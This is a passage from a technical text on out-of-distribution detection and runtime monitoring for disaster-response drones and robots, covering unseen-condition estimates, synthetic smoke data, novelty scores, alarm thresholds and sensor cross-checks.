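A training set that covered every kind of storm would still not cover everything that happens to images during an emergency. The damage classifier used after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024 failed at Dekle Beach because the field team had shrunk the images to send them over a weak wireless link. Manzini and colleagues had expected pixel size to depend on the aircraft, camera and altitude, but the same model of aircraft had photographed both Dekle Beach and, a day earlier, the town of Mayo.

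Each pixel covered 1.65 centimetres in the Mayo images, fine enough to show individual roof tiles, and 25.3 centimetres in the Dekle Beach images. A roof 10 metres wide would span about 606 pixels in the Mayo images and 40 in the Dekle Beach images. The Mayo file was 7.01 gigabytes and the Dekle Beach file was 15 megabytes.

Shrinking the map was reasonable because the emergency managers wanted to see it soon, and a person can still recognise a collapsed house in a coarse image. But the team judged the model's labels for the smaller map invalid and withheld them. They disagreed with the full-resolution labels 82.6% of the time, which is consistent with changed labels for 38 of the scene's 46 building outlines. This is strong evidence that the model was sensitive to resolution at Dekle Beach, but such a small scene is a weak basis for predicting the rate elsewhere.

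Another problem was that the building outlines came from an existing map and did not line up with the photographs, so the model sometimes labelled a patch of ground next to a house. Correcting the outlines changed 39.1% of the labels at Dekle Beach and six of seven in one image of flooding in Pennsylvania. The team's later paper describes the Dekle Beach result as a performance loss of at least 39.1%, but the original comparison measured only how often the two sets of labels differed, with no check on which was right.

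The storm caused neither problem. An engineer writing the system's operating limits would probably have thought of wind and cloud but might well have left out a slow internet connection. Developers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) argues that nobody can define operating limits that cover every situation a vehicle will meet, so the vehicle must be able to cope with untested conditions.

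### Estimating how much is still unseen

Engineers who cannot list every condition can still estimate how often a new one will turn up. The standard method is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). It needs only two numbers, the number of observations n and the number of types that have occurred exactly once, f₁:

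P(next observation is a new type) ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose an agency has recorded 200 flights and sorted them by condition, such as "grass fire, light smoke, midday". If 30 conditions occurred only once each, an estimated 30 / 200, or about 15%, of future flights will encounter a condition that is not in the records.

This works because we can treat any of the 200 flights as if it came last. It would have been a surprise only if none of the other 199 had the same condition, which is true of exactly 30 flights. So 15% of the recorded flights would have been surprises, and the next flight should have roughly the same chance of being one.

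The algebra gives the same answer. Let p_j be the probability of condition j. The chance that n flights all miss it is (1 − p_j)ⁿ, so the expected probability of meeting an unseen condition on the next flight is

Σ p_j (1 − p_j)ⁿ

The chance that exactly one flight meets condition j is n p_j (1 − p_j)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all conditions gives the expected value of f₁, and dividing by n leaves

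Σ p_j (1 − p_j)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ only by a factor of (1 − p_j) in each term, which is close to 1 for rare conditions. The estimate is slightly too high on average, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case expected squared error at no more than 0.6179/n. For 200 flights, that is a typical error of up to about 5.6 percentage points, so the 15% is rough even when all the assumptions hold.

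**The choice of categories** affects the result more than this error does. Five kinds of vegetation, four smoke densities, three times of day, three seasons and four altitudes make 720 combinations, so 200 flights cannot cover even a third of them. If engineers sort their flights that finely, many more conditions will occur only once and the estimate will rise. Coarser categories lower the estimate but may group scenes that a detector handles very differently.

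*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) demonstrates this with data from wearable motion sensors. Sorting 1,533 recordings by activity gave 14 types. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. Because one example is rarely enough to learn from, the paper also measures the share of probability that falls on types with fewer than a minimum number of examples. With very fine categories and a minimum of five examples, that share was about 95%. These are not robot data, and the 95% depends on the chosen categories, but the number of types of fire multiplies in the same way as more details are included.

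The unit of counting matters too, because the estimate requires independent observations. In the FLAME 3 dataset, hardly any condition appears in only one image, so counting by image gives an estimate close to zero. Counting by burn and sorting by vegetation gives 33%, because roughly two of the six burns have vegetation that no other burn shares. Sorting the burns by site gives 100%, because all six sites are different. Six burns are too few for a useful estimate, but the figure near zero is clearly the wrong one for an agency preparing to fly somewhere new. Counting by flight would be misleading in the same way if two hundred flights covered the same few fires.

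A changing climate breaks the assumption that future flights come from the same distribution as past ones. Jong and colleagues write that wildfires are becoming more drastic as the climate becomes more extreme, but they mention this only as background and give no measurements. Suppose 5% of next season's flights meet conditions that did not exist before. The chance of meeting a new condition then rises from 15% to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15, or about 19%, and the extra 4 points could not be detected from the 200 old flights. Records from prescribed burns have a similar flaw, since they can only be used to estimate how often the next prescribed burn will be new.

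*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) fixes some of these problems with a way to estimate the chance that an AI system will fail in a way its testers have not yet seen. Testers are tempted to check the estimate after every trial and stop as soon as it looks low enough, but doing so makes an ordinary confidence bound unreliable. Li and colleagues derive an upper bound that stays valid however often testers check. They tried it on coding software, but the method is general.

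If the distribution is fixed, the chance of an unseen failure can only fall as testing continues. Li and colleagues also extend their method to tests drawn from a different distribution than real use, provided the difference is known. An agency could use this to correct for flying too often at midday, but not for how next decade's fires will differ, because nobody knows how often each kind will occur.

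A Good–Turing estimate also doesn't show which conditions are missing or how dangerous they are. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each type by the harm a mistake would cause. That works for types with too few examples, but nobody can assign a weight to a type that nobody has seen.

### Simulated fires and synthetic smoke

Simulation can help fill the gaps, since it can produce images of severe wildfires without endangering anyone. It can also provide exact labels, which are hard to draw by hand around something as diffuse as smoke. Evidence so far suggests that synthetic images help most as a supplement to real ones.

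*Generative AI for Enhanced Wildfire Detection* (Gaba, 2025) tests synthetic smoke as the only labelled training data. Gaba cut smoke plumes out of photographs and pasted them onto smoke-free views from California's fixed wildfire cameras. Networks trained on these composites outlined the synthetic smoke accurately but found only part of the smoke in real photographs. Gaba suspects that the pasted smoke stood out too sharply from the background, so the networks never learned to follow faint edges. Adding unlabelled real images to the training did not close the gap. Gaba then tried to make the smoke more realistic with image-generating networks, one of which produced hazy pictures unfit for training. Estimating the transparency of each smoke pixel looked more promising.

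*MFGDiffusion* (2025) reports a better result with a newer kind of image generator. Its developers used a large multimodal model to filter out poor synthetic smoke images, and they report that combining the rest with real photographs significantly improved smoke detection. The results may differ partly because most of Gaba's networks had labels only for synthetic smoke. But he also fine-tuned one network on labelled real photographs and still saw significant room for improvement, so a lack of real labels may not fully explain the difference.

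A simulator also reproduces only what its designers included. *SmokeSeer* (2025), a method for removing smoke from drone video, used both computer-generated scenes and footage from a county fire department. The real footage had smoke that moved unpredictably in the wind and blur from the drone's movement, and it came from colour and thermal cameras that were not properly aligned. Accuracy could not be measured on the real footage because there was no reliable smoke-free version of the same scenes for comparison.

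Engineers can avoid some of this by hiding visual details from the part of the system that they train in simulation. In *Autonomous Drone for Dynamic Smoke Plume Tracking* (2025), the drone's controller learned to follow smoke in a simulator, using black-and-white masks of where the smoke was instead of camera images. A separate network made the masks from the images, and they looked much alike in simulation and reality, which made it easier to move the controller to a real drone. The network that makes the masks still has to recognise real smoke, so unfamiliar images remain a problem for that network.

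Synthetic data work best when engineers know what is missing and can reproduce it easily. Shrinking training images to 25 centimetres per pixel takes a few lines of code and no physics, and it might have prepared the hurricane model for Dekle Beach, although some damage is invisible at that scale. But nobody had a reason to do it before the storm. Simulated flights also cannot be included in a Good–Turing count, because engineers choose how often each condition occurs in a simulator.

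## Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

However many images engineers collect before a mission, the robot will see some frames unlike any of them. To react to these frames, it needs a **novelty score** S(x), a number computed from the image or from values inside the network and meant to be higher for unfamiliar inputs. The robot raises an alarm when S(x) reaches a fixed threshold λ. The scores below differ in what they measure, how much computing they need, and which unfamiliar images they miss.

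### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability with its sign reversed:

S(x) = −max_k p_k(x)

It uses only the confidences that the classifier already produces, so it costs almost nothing. Its weakness is the overconfidence described earlier.

**Energy** keeps the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards:

E(x) = −T · log[exp(f₁(x)/T) + … + exp(f_K(x)/T)]

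T is a constant, often 1. Higher energy suggests a less familiar image. Softmax gives the same probabilities for the scores (2, 1, 0) and (−8, −9, −10), but their energies when T = 1 are −2.4 and 7.6, so a threshold between the two would separate them.

Energy takes as little computation as softmax, but it helps only if unfamiliar images produce low class scores. Shah found that they mostly did not on the apple-leaf network. Energy had an AUROC of 0.516 for cars and 0.404 for flowers, where 0.5 is guessing, so it did about as badly as softmax. Energy can also fail in the setting of Hein and colleagues' theorem. If the leading class score keeps rising as the input is scaled up, the energy keeps falling, and the image appears increasingly familiar.

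### Distances from the training images

The network's second-to-last layer turns each image into a list of numbers called features, written here as z. Engineers can compare a new image's features with those of the training images.

The **Mahalanobis distance** summarises the training features with a mean μ_k for each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary around those means:

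S(x) = min_k (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

The matrix weighs each deviation relative to normal variation. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another, unrelated to it, has 0.1. A deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the score if it occurs in the first feature and 25 if it occurs in the second. For 512 features, the matrix takes up about a megabyte, which a small onboard computer can easily hold.

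This distance works poorly when unfamiliar images differ only slightly from familiar ones. Ren and colleagues showed this in 2021 and proposed a correction, according to *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026). Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single mean for all the training images, which removes variation that every class shares. A more recent variant, Mahalanobis++, first scales each list of features to length 1.

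The **nearest-neighbour distance** makes no assumption about the shape of each class. It is the distance to the k-th closest training image:

S(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Using the fifth-closest image, for example, instead of the closest prevents one odd training image from making everything near it look familiar. The drawback is that the method must keep the training features in memory. Storing 512 features for each of the 17,624 building labels in the hurricane training set would take about 36 megabytes. Storing 2,048 features for each of the 1.2 million training images in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, would take about 10 gigabytes.

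Shah tried a version of this on the apple-leaf network, scoring each image by its distance to the five nearest training images. This score separated flowers from leaves with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with softmax's 0.415 in the paper's results table and 0.58 in its text. The network's features already distinguished the two, but the softmax step lost most of that information.

Both distances fail when the network gives an unfamiliar image nearly the same features as a familiar one. Training a network to separate fire from no fire does little to make it keep details that distinguish burning peat from burning pine needles.

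### Rebuilding the image

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder e compresses an image into a short code, and the decoder d tries to rebuild the image from it. Engineers train the pair on familiar images only and use the reconstruction error as the score:

S(x) = ‖x − d(e(x))‖²

Duckietown (2025), a robotics teaching platform, explains that an input counts as unfamiliar when an autoencoder fails to reconstruct it. It adds that variational autoencoders, a widely used type, are hard to run on small devices. Detection with an autoencoder needs neither class labels nor a classifier, so it can also protect software without one.

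Reconstruction error measures how hard an image is to redraw, which is only loosely related to how unfamiliar the image is. Unfamiliar smoke that fills the frame with smooth grey could get a low score because it is easy to redraw. A familiar forest could get a high score because it is full of fine branches.

### Training with sample outliers

The training on unrelated photographs that helped the apple-leaf network is known as outlier exposure. It minimises the usual classification loss plus a penalty for each outlier x′:

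loss = classification loss + w · [−(1/K) · Σ log p_k(x′)]

The weight w sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty is smallest when all K labels get equal confidence. With five labels, equal confidences give a penalty of 1.61, while 0.96 for one label and 0.01 for each of the others gives 3.69. In flight, the robot still uses the softmax score, so it needs no extra computation.

An energy version trains the network to give familiar images low energy and outliers high energy. Shah used 1,600 photographs of unrelated objects as outliers and reached an AUROC of 0.938 for cars and 0.952 for flowers, while accuracy on leaves fell from 93.4% to 92.3%. A network with a sixth output for "none of these" reached an AUROC of at least 0.999 on every test set. Shah treats this as an upper limit because it assumes labelled outliers from the start, although the other two methods used the same outliers.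 Close-up photographs of leaves look much alike, which may make other images unusually easy to tell apart from them. The "not known" label described earlier worked far less well for an object detector.

The outliers also have to resemble what the robot will meet. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods on the same sets of images. On a task with ten familiar classes, outlier exposure raised AUROC for slightly different images from 0.880 to 0.948. With 200 familiar classes, it raised that figure only from 0.833 to 0.848, and it lowered AUROC for very different images from 0.901 to 0.890.

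### Setting the threshold and measuring the result

Engineers can set the threshold, λ, without any unfamiliar images. They compute the score for familiar images kept out of training and choose the value that 95% of the scores fall below. With 1,000 images, this is roughly the 950th-lowest score. The robot will then flag about 5% of familiar frames, if the mission's familiar frames resemble those images. A thousand consecutive frames from one flight are a poor choice for setting λ, because they show nearly the same scene.

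This procedure controls false alarms but doesn't measure how many unfamiliar frames the robot will catch. To estimate that, researchers need test images that they have decided to treat as novel. AUROC summarises performance over all possible thresholds. The miss rate, usually called by the less clear name FPR95, is the share of novel images that the system accepts as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

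Some researchers swap the two groups. Zhang and colleagues count novel images as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar images flagged as novel when the threshold catches 95% of novel ones. Comparing published values therefore requires checking which definition the researchers used.

AUROC can hide large differences in miss rate. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports two sets of novel images on which one classifier's best AUROC values were almost equal, at 0.833 and 0.842. Its lowest miss rates were 48.2% on the first set and 65.0% on the second. A robot operates at one threshold, so the miss rate at that threshold matters more than AUROC, which averages over all thresholds.

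### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a drone records 100,000 frames, a little under an hour of video at 30 frames a second, and 100 of them are novel. A threshold that flags 5% of familiar frames produces 4,995 false alarms from the other 99,900. If it also flags 70% of the novel frames, it produces 70 true alarms, so only about 1.4% of the 5,065 alarms are correct.

In general, if a share π of frames is novel, the score catches a share c of them, and it flags a share a of familiar frames, then

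share of alarms that are right = πc / [πc + (1 − π)a]

For half the alarms to be right in this example, the drone could raise only 70 false alarms, which means flagging 0.07% of familiar frames instead of 5%. A threshold that strict would normally miss many more novel frames.

With the same threshold and catch rate, the share of alarms that are correct rises to about 78% on a flight where smoke makes a fifth of the frames novel. Benchmarks often contain at least as many novel images as familiar ones, so a detector that is precise on a benchmark may still produce mostly false alarms on a routine flight.

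An alarm that is right only 1.4% of the time still raises the chance that a frame is novel from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 72. That may justify a minor response, such as checking the next frames or another sensor, but hardly an emergency landing.

### Very different and slightly different images

Researchers often divide novel test images into "far" ones, which look very different from the training images, and "near" ones, which resemble them. For a drone trained on forest fires, an image taken through a mud-covered lens would probably be far, and an image of burning peat would probably be near. The table gives AUROC values from Zhang and colleagues for classifiers with 10 or 1,000 familiar classes.

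| Score | 10 classes, near | 10 classes, far | 1,000 classes, near | 1,000 classes, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
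| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | not tested | not tested |

No method was best on every test. Nearest-neighbour distance beat softmax on all the 10-class tests but did worse than softmax on near images with 1,000 classes. On those images, the plain Mahalanobis distance was only slightly better than guessing. The gap between near and far results with 1,000 classes is partly due to how Zhang and colleagues grouped the test sets, which was by how well detectors had performed on them.

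These results date from 2023, and both classifiers are small by current standards. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested newer and larger ones in 2026. The table gives the miss rates of EVA02-L, the most accurate of their eight conventional classifiers, with the best of 21 novelty scores for each set of images.

| Novel images | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
| Varied photographs from OpenImage-O | 5.8% |
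| NINCO, checked by hand for familiar objects | 16.9% |
| Textures | 21.2% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

The last set contains 655 photographs wrongly given one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. The team started with 2,597 photographs that an earlier review had failed to match to any of the labels, and kept those in which the annotators agreed on a specific object that none of the labels covered.

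Larger models helped only a little. The miss rate was 80.2% for ResNet-50, with 26 million parameters, and 64.4% for a classifier built on DINOv3, with 6.7 billion. Six of the eight classifiers did best with Mahalanobis++ or its relative version, so rescaling the features seems to fix much of what was wrong with the plain Mahalanobis distance.

All of these miss rates are somewhat optimistic, because the team picked the best score for each set after seeing the results. But photographs that had already misled human labellers are harder than most of what a robot will meet. The rates range from 1.2% to 65.0%, so a detector has no single miss rate that engineers could write into a safety case.

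Vision-language models provide another score, because they can compare an image with names outside the list of familiar classes. If A is the image's total similarity to the familiar names and B is its total similarity to a list of other names, then A / (A + B) is low for a novel image. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for 20 lookalikes of each familiar class. With those names, the best vision-language model missed 51.3% of the novel images, compared with 6.0% when it was given the correct names of the novel objects. The model could distinguish most of the objects, but only if someone had thought of the right names.

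*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports a similar gap for its vision-language method, with an AUROC of 0.842 on NINCO and 0.967 on textures. The labels "near" and "far" are not standard, though. Zhang and colleagues class NINCO as near and treat digitally corrupted ImageNet photographs as familiar, while *MM++* (2026) classes NINCO as far and the corrupted photographs as near. The disagreement over corrupted photographs matters for smoke, because a detector whose developers counted hazy images as familiar is meant not to flag a known scene dimmed by haze, even if the classifier has become unreliable.

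How an input looks to a person is also a poor guide to how a network will respond. Shah expected cars to be much easier than flowers to separate from apple leaves, but for most methods the two were about equally hard. Mistakes in building a test can also distort the results. *Decodable but Not Detectable* describes tests in which researchers labeled one of the training classes "novel" but left it in the familiar data used to fit the detector. The score then reflects this contamination as well as the detector's quality.

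### TARDIS on satellite images of disasters

*Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2024) tested a novelty detector called TARDIS on satellite images from xBD, a collection that covers hurricanes, floods, wildfires and earthquakes. TARDIS learns its score from a batch of unlabelled images from the new place. Engineers run these and some familiar images through the fixed model and record the values from one of its layers. A clustering algorithm then sorts all the images into many small groups. TARDIS labels the new images in a group "novel" if familiar images make up less than a set share of that group, such as 10%, and "familiar" otherwise.

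The last step trains a simple classifier, logistic regression, to predict these provisional labels from the layer's values. The classifier's output, between 0 and 1, is the novelty score for later images. The original model is unchanged, so its accuracy stays the same.

The xBD tests used a model that outlines buildings. Each test treated images from one event as familiar and images from another as novel.

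| Familiar event | Novel event | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding in Nepal | Flooding in the US Midwest | 1.00 |
| Hurricane Matthew | Flooding in Nepal | 0.98 |
| Hurricane Matthew | Earthquake in Mexico | 0.94 |
| Santa Rosa wildfire | Woolsey wildfire | 0.93 |

TARDIS even distinguished between two Californian wildfires. But differences in terrain, season or viewing angle may be enough to separate two events, and they don't necessarily make the building model less accurate. The model classified 76.9% of pixels correctly in the earthquake test, but Ekim and colleagues give no matching figure for Hurricane Matthew, so the size of the drop in accuracy is unknown. A high AUROC here is good evidence that the detector can recognise a new place, but only weak evidence that it can pick out the images the model gets wrong.

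The detector was worse at detecting new classes in a second collection, EuroSAT, which shows types of land use. When the team withheld one class at a time from training, AUROC was 1.00 for sea and lake but only 0.56 for highways. A version trained with the true labels reached only 0.63 for highways, so the clustering was not the main problem.

Ekim and colleagues also report that TARDIS matched or beat five other methods, with a mean AUROC of 0.95 on withheld classes, compared with 0.90 for softmax. But TARDIS's ten individual results for withheld classes average only 0.875, which would put it below softmax. For the other seven tests, they report a mean of 0.98, while the individual results average about 0.95. They do not explain these discrepancies, so their ranking of the methods is doubtful.

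Performance also depended heavily on the layer. In the test with the two floods, the FPR95 ranged from 9% to 100% across ten layers. Ekim and colleagues chose the best layer for each experiment using the true labels, which a disaster response team would not have. They had no such labels for farmland images from around the world, so they used a middle layer. TARDIS then flagged mostly deserts and polar regions, which is plausible for a model trained on farmland.

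A robot meeting something new has no batch of images to build this detector from. TARDIS suits a team that has finished a first flight over a disaster and wants to know where to check the model's output, or whether to trust the model on the next flight.

### A novelty detector on a small robot

A score is useful to a moving robot only if it arrives in time. Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, tested this on a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot that drives around a model town. Its only computer, a cheap single-board Raspberry Pi 3B+, ran both the detector and the lane-following software.

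The detector used a variational autoencoder, which turns each image into a set of probability distributions, one for each number in its code. The score adds up how far these distributions are from a standard bell curve:

S(x) = Σ D_KL( q(zᵢ | x) ‖ p(zᵢ) )

Here q is the distribution that the encoder produces for the i-th number, p is the standard bell curve, and D_KL measures the difference between them. The sum covers only the numbers that respond most to novelty. Training keeps these differences small for familiar images. Computing the score requires only the encoder, so the system does not have to rebuild the image.

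Yuhas and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 2,350 photographs of real streets and then on about 620 images of the empty test track. In each run, the robot drove towards an obstacle 70 centimetres away and was supposed to make an emergency stop when the score exceeded the threshold. It stopped in time in 35 of 40 runs, or 87.5%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 74% to 95%.

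In all five collisions, the robot had photographed the obstacle and the image's score was above the threshold, but the result came too late. The detector usually took about 0.54 seconds per image, during which the camera captured about 16 more frames that the detector never examined. Just before the collisions, the detector took between 0.62 and 1.33 seconds. The operating system did not guarantee when a task would finish, which Yuhas and colleagues identify as a likely cause of the delays.

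The threshold was also low. It was set at the 80th percentile of scores on familiar images, so about one familiar image in five would exceed it. The detector examined about seven images per run. If false alarms were independent, the robot would have had a 79% chance of stopping at least once in seven images of an empty track. False alarms on neighbouring images are probably not independent, but the experiment included no runs without an obstacle to measure the actual rate. Some of the 35 stops may therefore have been false alarms that happened to occur when an obstacle was present.

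A follow-up a year later addressed both problems. Yuhas and Easwaran (2022), in *Demo Abstract*, used a faster computer (a Jetson Nano with 2 gigabytes of memory) and an operating system modified to meet deadlines. They dropped confetti in front of the robot to imitate snow, and the detector looked for unfamiliar movement between frames. The detector always responded in less than 800 milliseconds and stopped the robot in the confetti. Without confetti, the robot reached the end of the track with no false alarm. The paper does not give the number of runs.

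Each running alone, the novelty detector took about 53 milliseconds per input and the robot's object detector about 163 milliseconds. When both ran alongside the lane-following software, the processor was almost fully occupied, the memory was full, and the object detector slowed drastically. A safety component can therefore weaken the perception it is supposed to protect. Later work on the same platform shrinks the novelty detector, for example by removing unimportant connections from the network or storing its numbers with less precision.

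A delay matters less at the low speeds used in laboratories. A drone flying at 10 metres a second would travel 8 metres during an 800-millisecond delay, before it began to brake.

### What no score can guarantee

A generative model offers a seemingly more principled but unreliable score. It learns an estimate of p(x), the probability density of familiar images, and engineers could flag any image with a low density. But such models can give foreign images unusually high densities, as Nalisnick and colleagues showed in *Do deep generative models know what they don't know?* (2018). In their best-known example, models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to photographs of animals and vehicles.

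An image can have a high density without being typical. Suppose an "image" consists of 1,000 independent numbers, each drawn from a standard bell curve. The density is highest when every number is zero, but the squares of the numbers in a real sample almost always add up to about 1,000. The all-zero image has about e⁵⁰⁰ times the density of a typical sample, yet looks nothing like one. A camera frame filled with even grey smoke could be a real example. Flagging unusually high densities as well as low ones would catch this case, but would miss an unfamiliar image whose density happened to be typical.

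The other limit applies to every detector. A detector built using only familiar images must accept some set of possible images, or it would flag everything. The novel images on the next mission could all fall within that set, and the detector would then miss every one. Nothing in the familiar data rules this out. Fang and colleagues proved formal versions of this limit in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), showing that no method can learn to detect novelty well for every possible combination of familiar and novel data.

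Detecting novel data becomes possible when engineers can restrict what those data may look like. The first requirement is that novel and familiar images rarely overlap. Zhang and colleagues' definition of out-of-distribution data requires them to lie almost entirely where familiar data have almost no probability. Light smoke violates this requirement because the same hazy image could come from a familiar flight or a new one.

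Even if familiar and novel images don't overlap, the detector has to estimate the boundary between them from a finite sample. The training images must cover the familiar region closely enough to show where it ends, and the detector must be flexible enough to follow that boundary without treating every gap between training images as novel. Images from six prescribed burns are unlikely to be enough. A detector that works on features also needs a network that separates novel images from familiar ones. The apple-leaf network did this, but the EuroSAT network largely failed to do it for highways.

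Using sample outliers can remove the need for some of these assumptions, but it adds the assumption that future novelties will resemble the samples. Engineers can test these assumptions only with novelties they already have, for instance by leaving one burn or one type of vegetation out of the familiar data and measuring how many of its images the detector fails to flag as unfamiliar.

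## Checking perception against time, other sensors and operating limits

A novelty score compares a single image with the training images. A **runtime monitor** is any component that raises an alarm during operation when a robot's perception may be unreliable. It can also use earlier frames, other sensors, the approved operating conditions and the robot's progress on its task. Engineers first have to decide what should trigger the alarm.

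### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

An unfamiliar image is not in itself a sign of danger, so McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* that a monitor should respond to uncertainty about the robot's task, such as whether it is about to crash. They imagine a ground robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. If it enters a building with black ceilings, a novelty detector can raise an alarm, although the colour of the ceiling does not affect whether the robot hits anything.

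Whether an image is familiar and whether the model labels it correctly are separate questions, so a fire drone can meet four cases:

| Image | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A car on a road, labelled "vehicle" | Glare on a metal roof, labelled "flame" |
| Unfamiliar | The same car under an orange sky, labelled "vehicle" | Burning peat, labelled "bare ground" |

A perfect novelty detector would flag only the two unfamiliar images. It would interrupt the drone because of the orange sky and miss the error caused by the glare. A perfect error detector would flag the glare and the peat.

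Error detectors are harder to build, because engineers have no examples of the errors a model will make in conditions they have never recorded. The alarm about the orange sky also has some merit. The label on the car happens to be correct, but engineers can no longer use the model's test accuracy to predict whether it will label the next thousand orange frames correctly. Novelty is weak evidence of a mistake but still a reason for caution, and whether that caution is worthwhile depends on how much it hinders the mission.

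### What a monitor is worth to the whole robot

AUROC and miss rates describe a detector on its own. To judge how much it helps the robot, engineers need to know how many dangerous errors it prevents, how many remain, and how much useful operation it stops. Suppose a drone without a monitor would make a dangerous error on 20 of 1,000 flights. A monitor that stops the drone in time on 14 of those flights leaves 6 errors. If it also ends 150 of the 980 safe flights early, the agency loses about 15% of its useful flights.

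Under these measures, an alarm counts only if it changes the outcome. The Duckiebot's five late alarms removed no hazard, but a test on stored images would have counted them as successes.

McAllister and colleagues measured something close to this using recorded drives of a remote-control car. They trained their models in one building and tested them on 29,138 short movements in another. When a monitor raised an alarm, the car signalled a person to take over, and the researchers assumed that the person always prevented the crash. The table gives the share of crashes averted when the alarm threshold was set so that the car drove itself 50% or 90% of the time.

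| Monitor | 50% autonomous | 90% autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty score alone | 23.6% | 7.6% |
| One collision predictor | 85.3% | 50.7% |
| One collision predictor and the novelty score | 81.3% | 7.6% |
| Ensemble of collision predictors | 89.6% | 65.2% |
| Ensemble with rebuilt images (explained below) | 91.4% | 64.0% |

Handing over control at random half the time should avert roughly half the crashes, so the novelty score did worse than chance. This may be because a plain wall often fills the image just before a crash, and a generative model can easily reproduce plain images. Adding the novelty score to the collision predictor also made the predictor worse.

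This novelty score was a generative model's density estimate, and the distance-based scores might have done better. The experiment still shows that a monitor can react strongly to a new building yet be nearly useless for preventing crashes there.

### Agreement over time

The simplest way to use several frames is to require several alarms in a row. If each familiar frame independently has a probability a of causing a false alarm, the probability that k particular frames all cause one is aᵏ. With a = 0.05 and k = 3, that is 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000. An hour of video at 30 frames a second has 108,000 frames, so single-frame alarms would go off about 5,400 times and runs of three only about 13 times.

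The rule delays the response until at least the third frame, and often longer because the detector misses some novel frames. If the detector catches each novel frame with a probability of 0.7, independently of the others, the first detection takes 1.4 frames on average and the first run of three takes 6.4. The extra five frames take about 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second, during which a drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 1.7 metres. At the Duckiebot's 0.54 seconds per image, they would take 2.7 seconds, and the same drone would cover 27 metres.

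This rule fails in smoke because the frames are no longer independent. If haze raises the score above the threshold on every frame, the drone gets its three alarms in the first three frames and stays in alarm until the smoke clears. That is useful if the smoke has made the detector unreliable, but if the detector still works, the rule removes no false alarms. Waiting does not help with persistent misses either, because a score that is low for one frame of burning peat will probably be low for the next hundred.

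A monitor can also compare the perception system's outputs from one frame to the next. If a detector reports a person in 20 frames and then stops while the same patch of ground is still in view, either the person has become hidden or the detector has failed. This check can reveal some misses that leave no bounding box to examine, but it cannot help with a person the detector never found.

The same idea applies to a robot's planned movements. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel, first published in 2024, for robots that push, lift and cover objects. The robot's control model plans a sequence of h actions but executes only the first k before planning again, so successive plans overlap by h − k steps. For example, if the robot plans 16 steps and executes 8, it plans the other 8 twice.

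The model can produce a range of plausible plans for the same situation, so Sentinel compares the two probability distributions over the overlapping steps instead of two individual plans. A large difference suggests erratic behaviour, such as repeatedly switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. Engineers set the alarm threshold using successful runs, so they do not need to collect failures. A robot that keeps making the same wrong plan passes this check, so Agia adds a vision-language model to detect lack of progress.

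### Agreement between sensors

A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose a colour camera's detector misses 20% of people and a thermal camera's detector misses 30%. If the misses are independent, only 6% of people are missed by both. But if branches hide 15% of the people from both cameras, the two detectors together miss at least 15%.

The detectors will also often disagree when both work as expected. If their misses are independent, exactly one of them would find the person in 38% of cases. A monitor that stopped the drone at every disagreement would interrupt it often, and a disagreement does not show which sensor is wrong. Over a fire, the thermal camera may have detected a person in the smoke or only a warm piece of cardboard. Radar passes through smoke much better than visible light, so it could confirm that something solid is there, but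 not that it is a person.

Maps provide another check. If a detector reports a vehicle in the middle of a lake, either the label or the estimated position is probably wrong. In a flood, though, what looks like a lake may be a street that was dry when the map was made. The map can also be misaligned with the images, as the building outlines were at Dekle Beach. A monitor that treated the map as correct would then attribute the error to the wrong component.

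A system can check whether a detection is **physically plausible** with only a few measurements. If each thermal pixel covers 17.6 centimetres of ground, as in the FLAME 3 images, a "person" 20 pixels wide would be 3.5 metres across, so the label must be wrong. A detection that moves 5 metres between frames at 30 frames a second would be travelling at 150 metres a second, which suggests that the detector has confused two objects. These checks miss plausible errors, such as labelling a person-sized glowing log as a person.

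### Monitoring written operating limits

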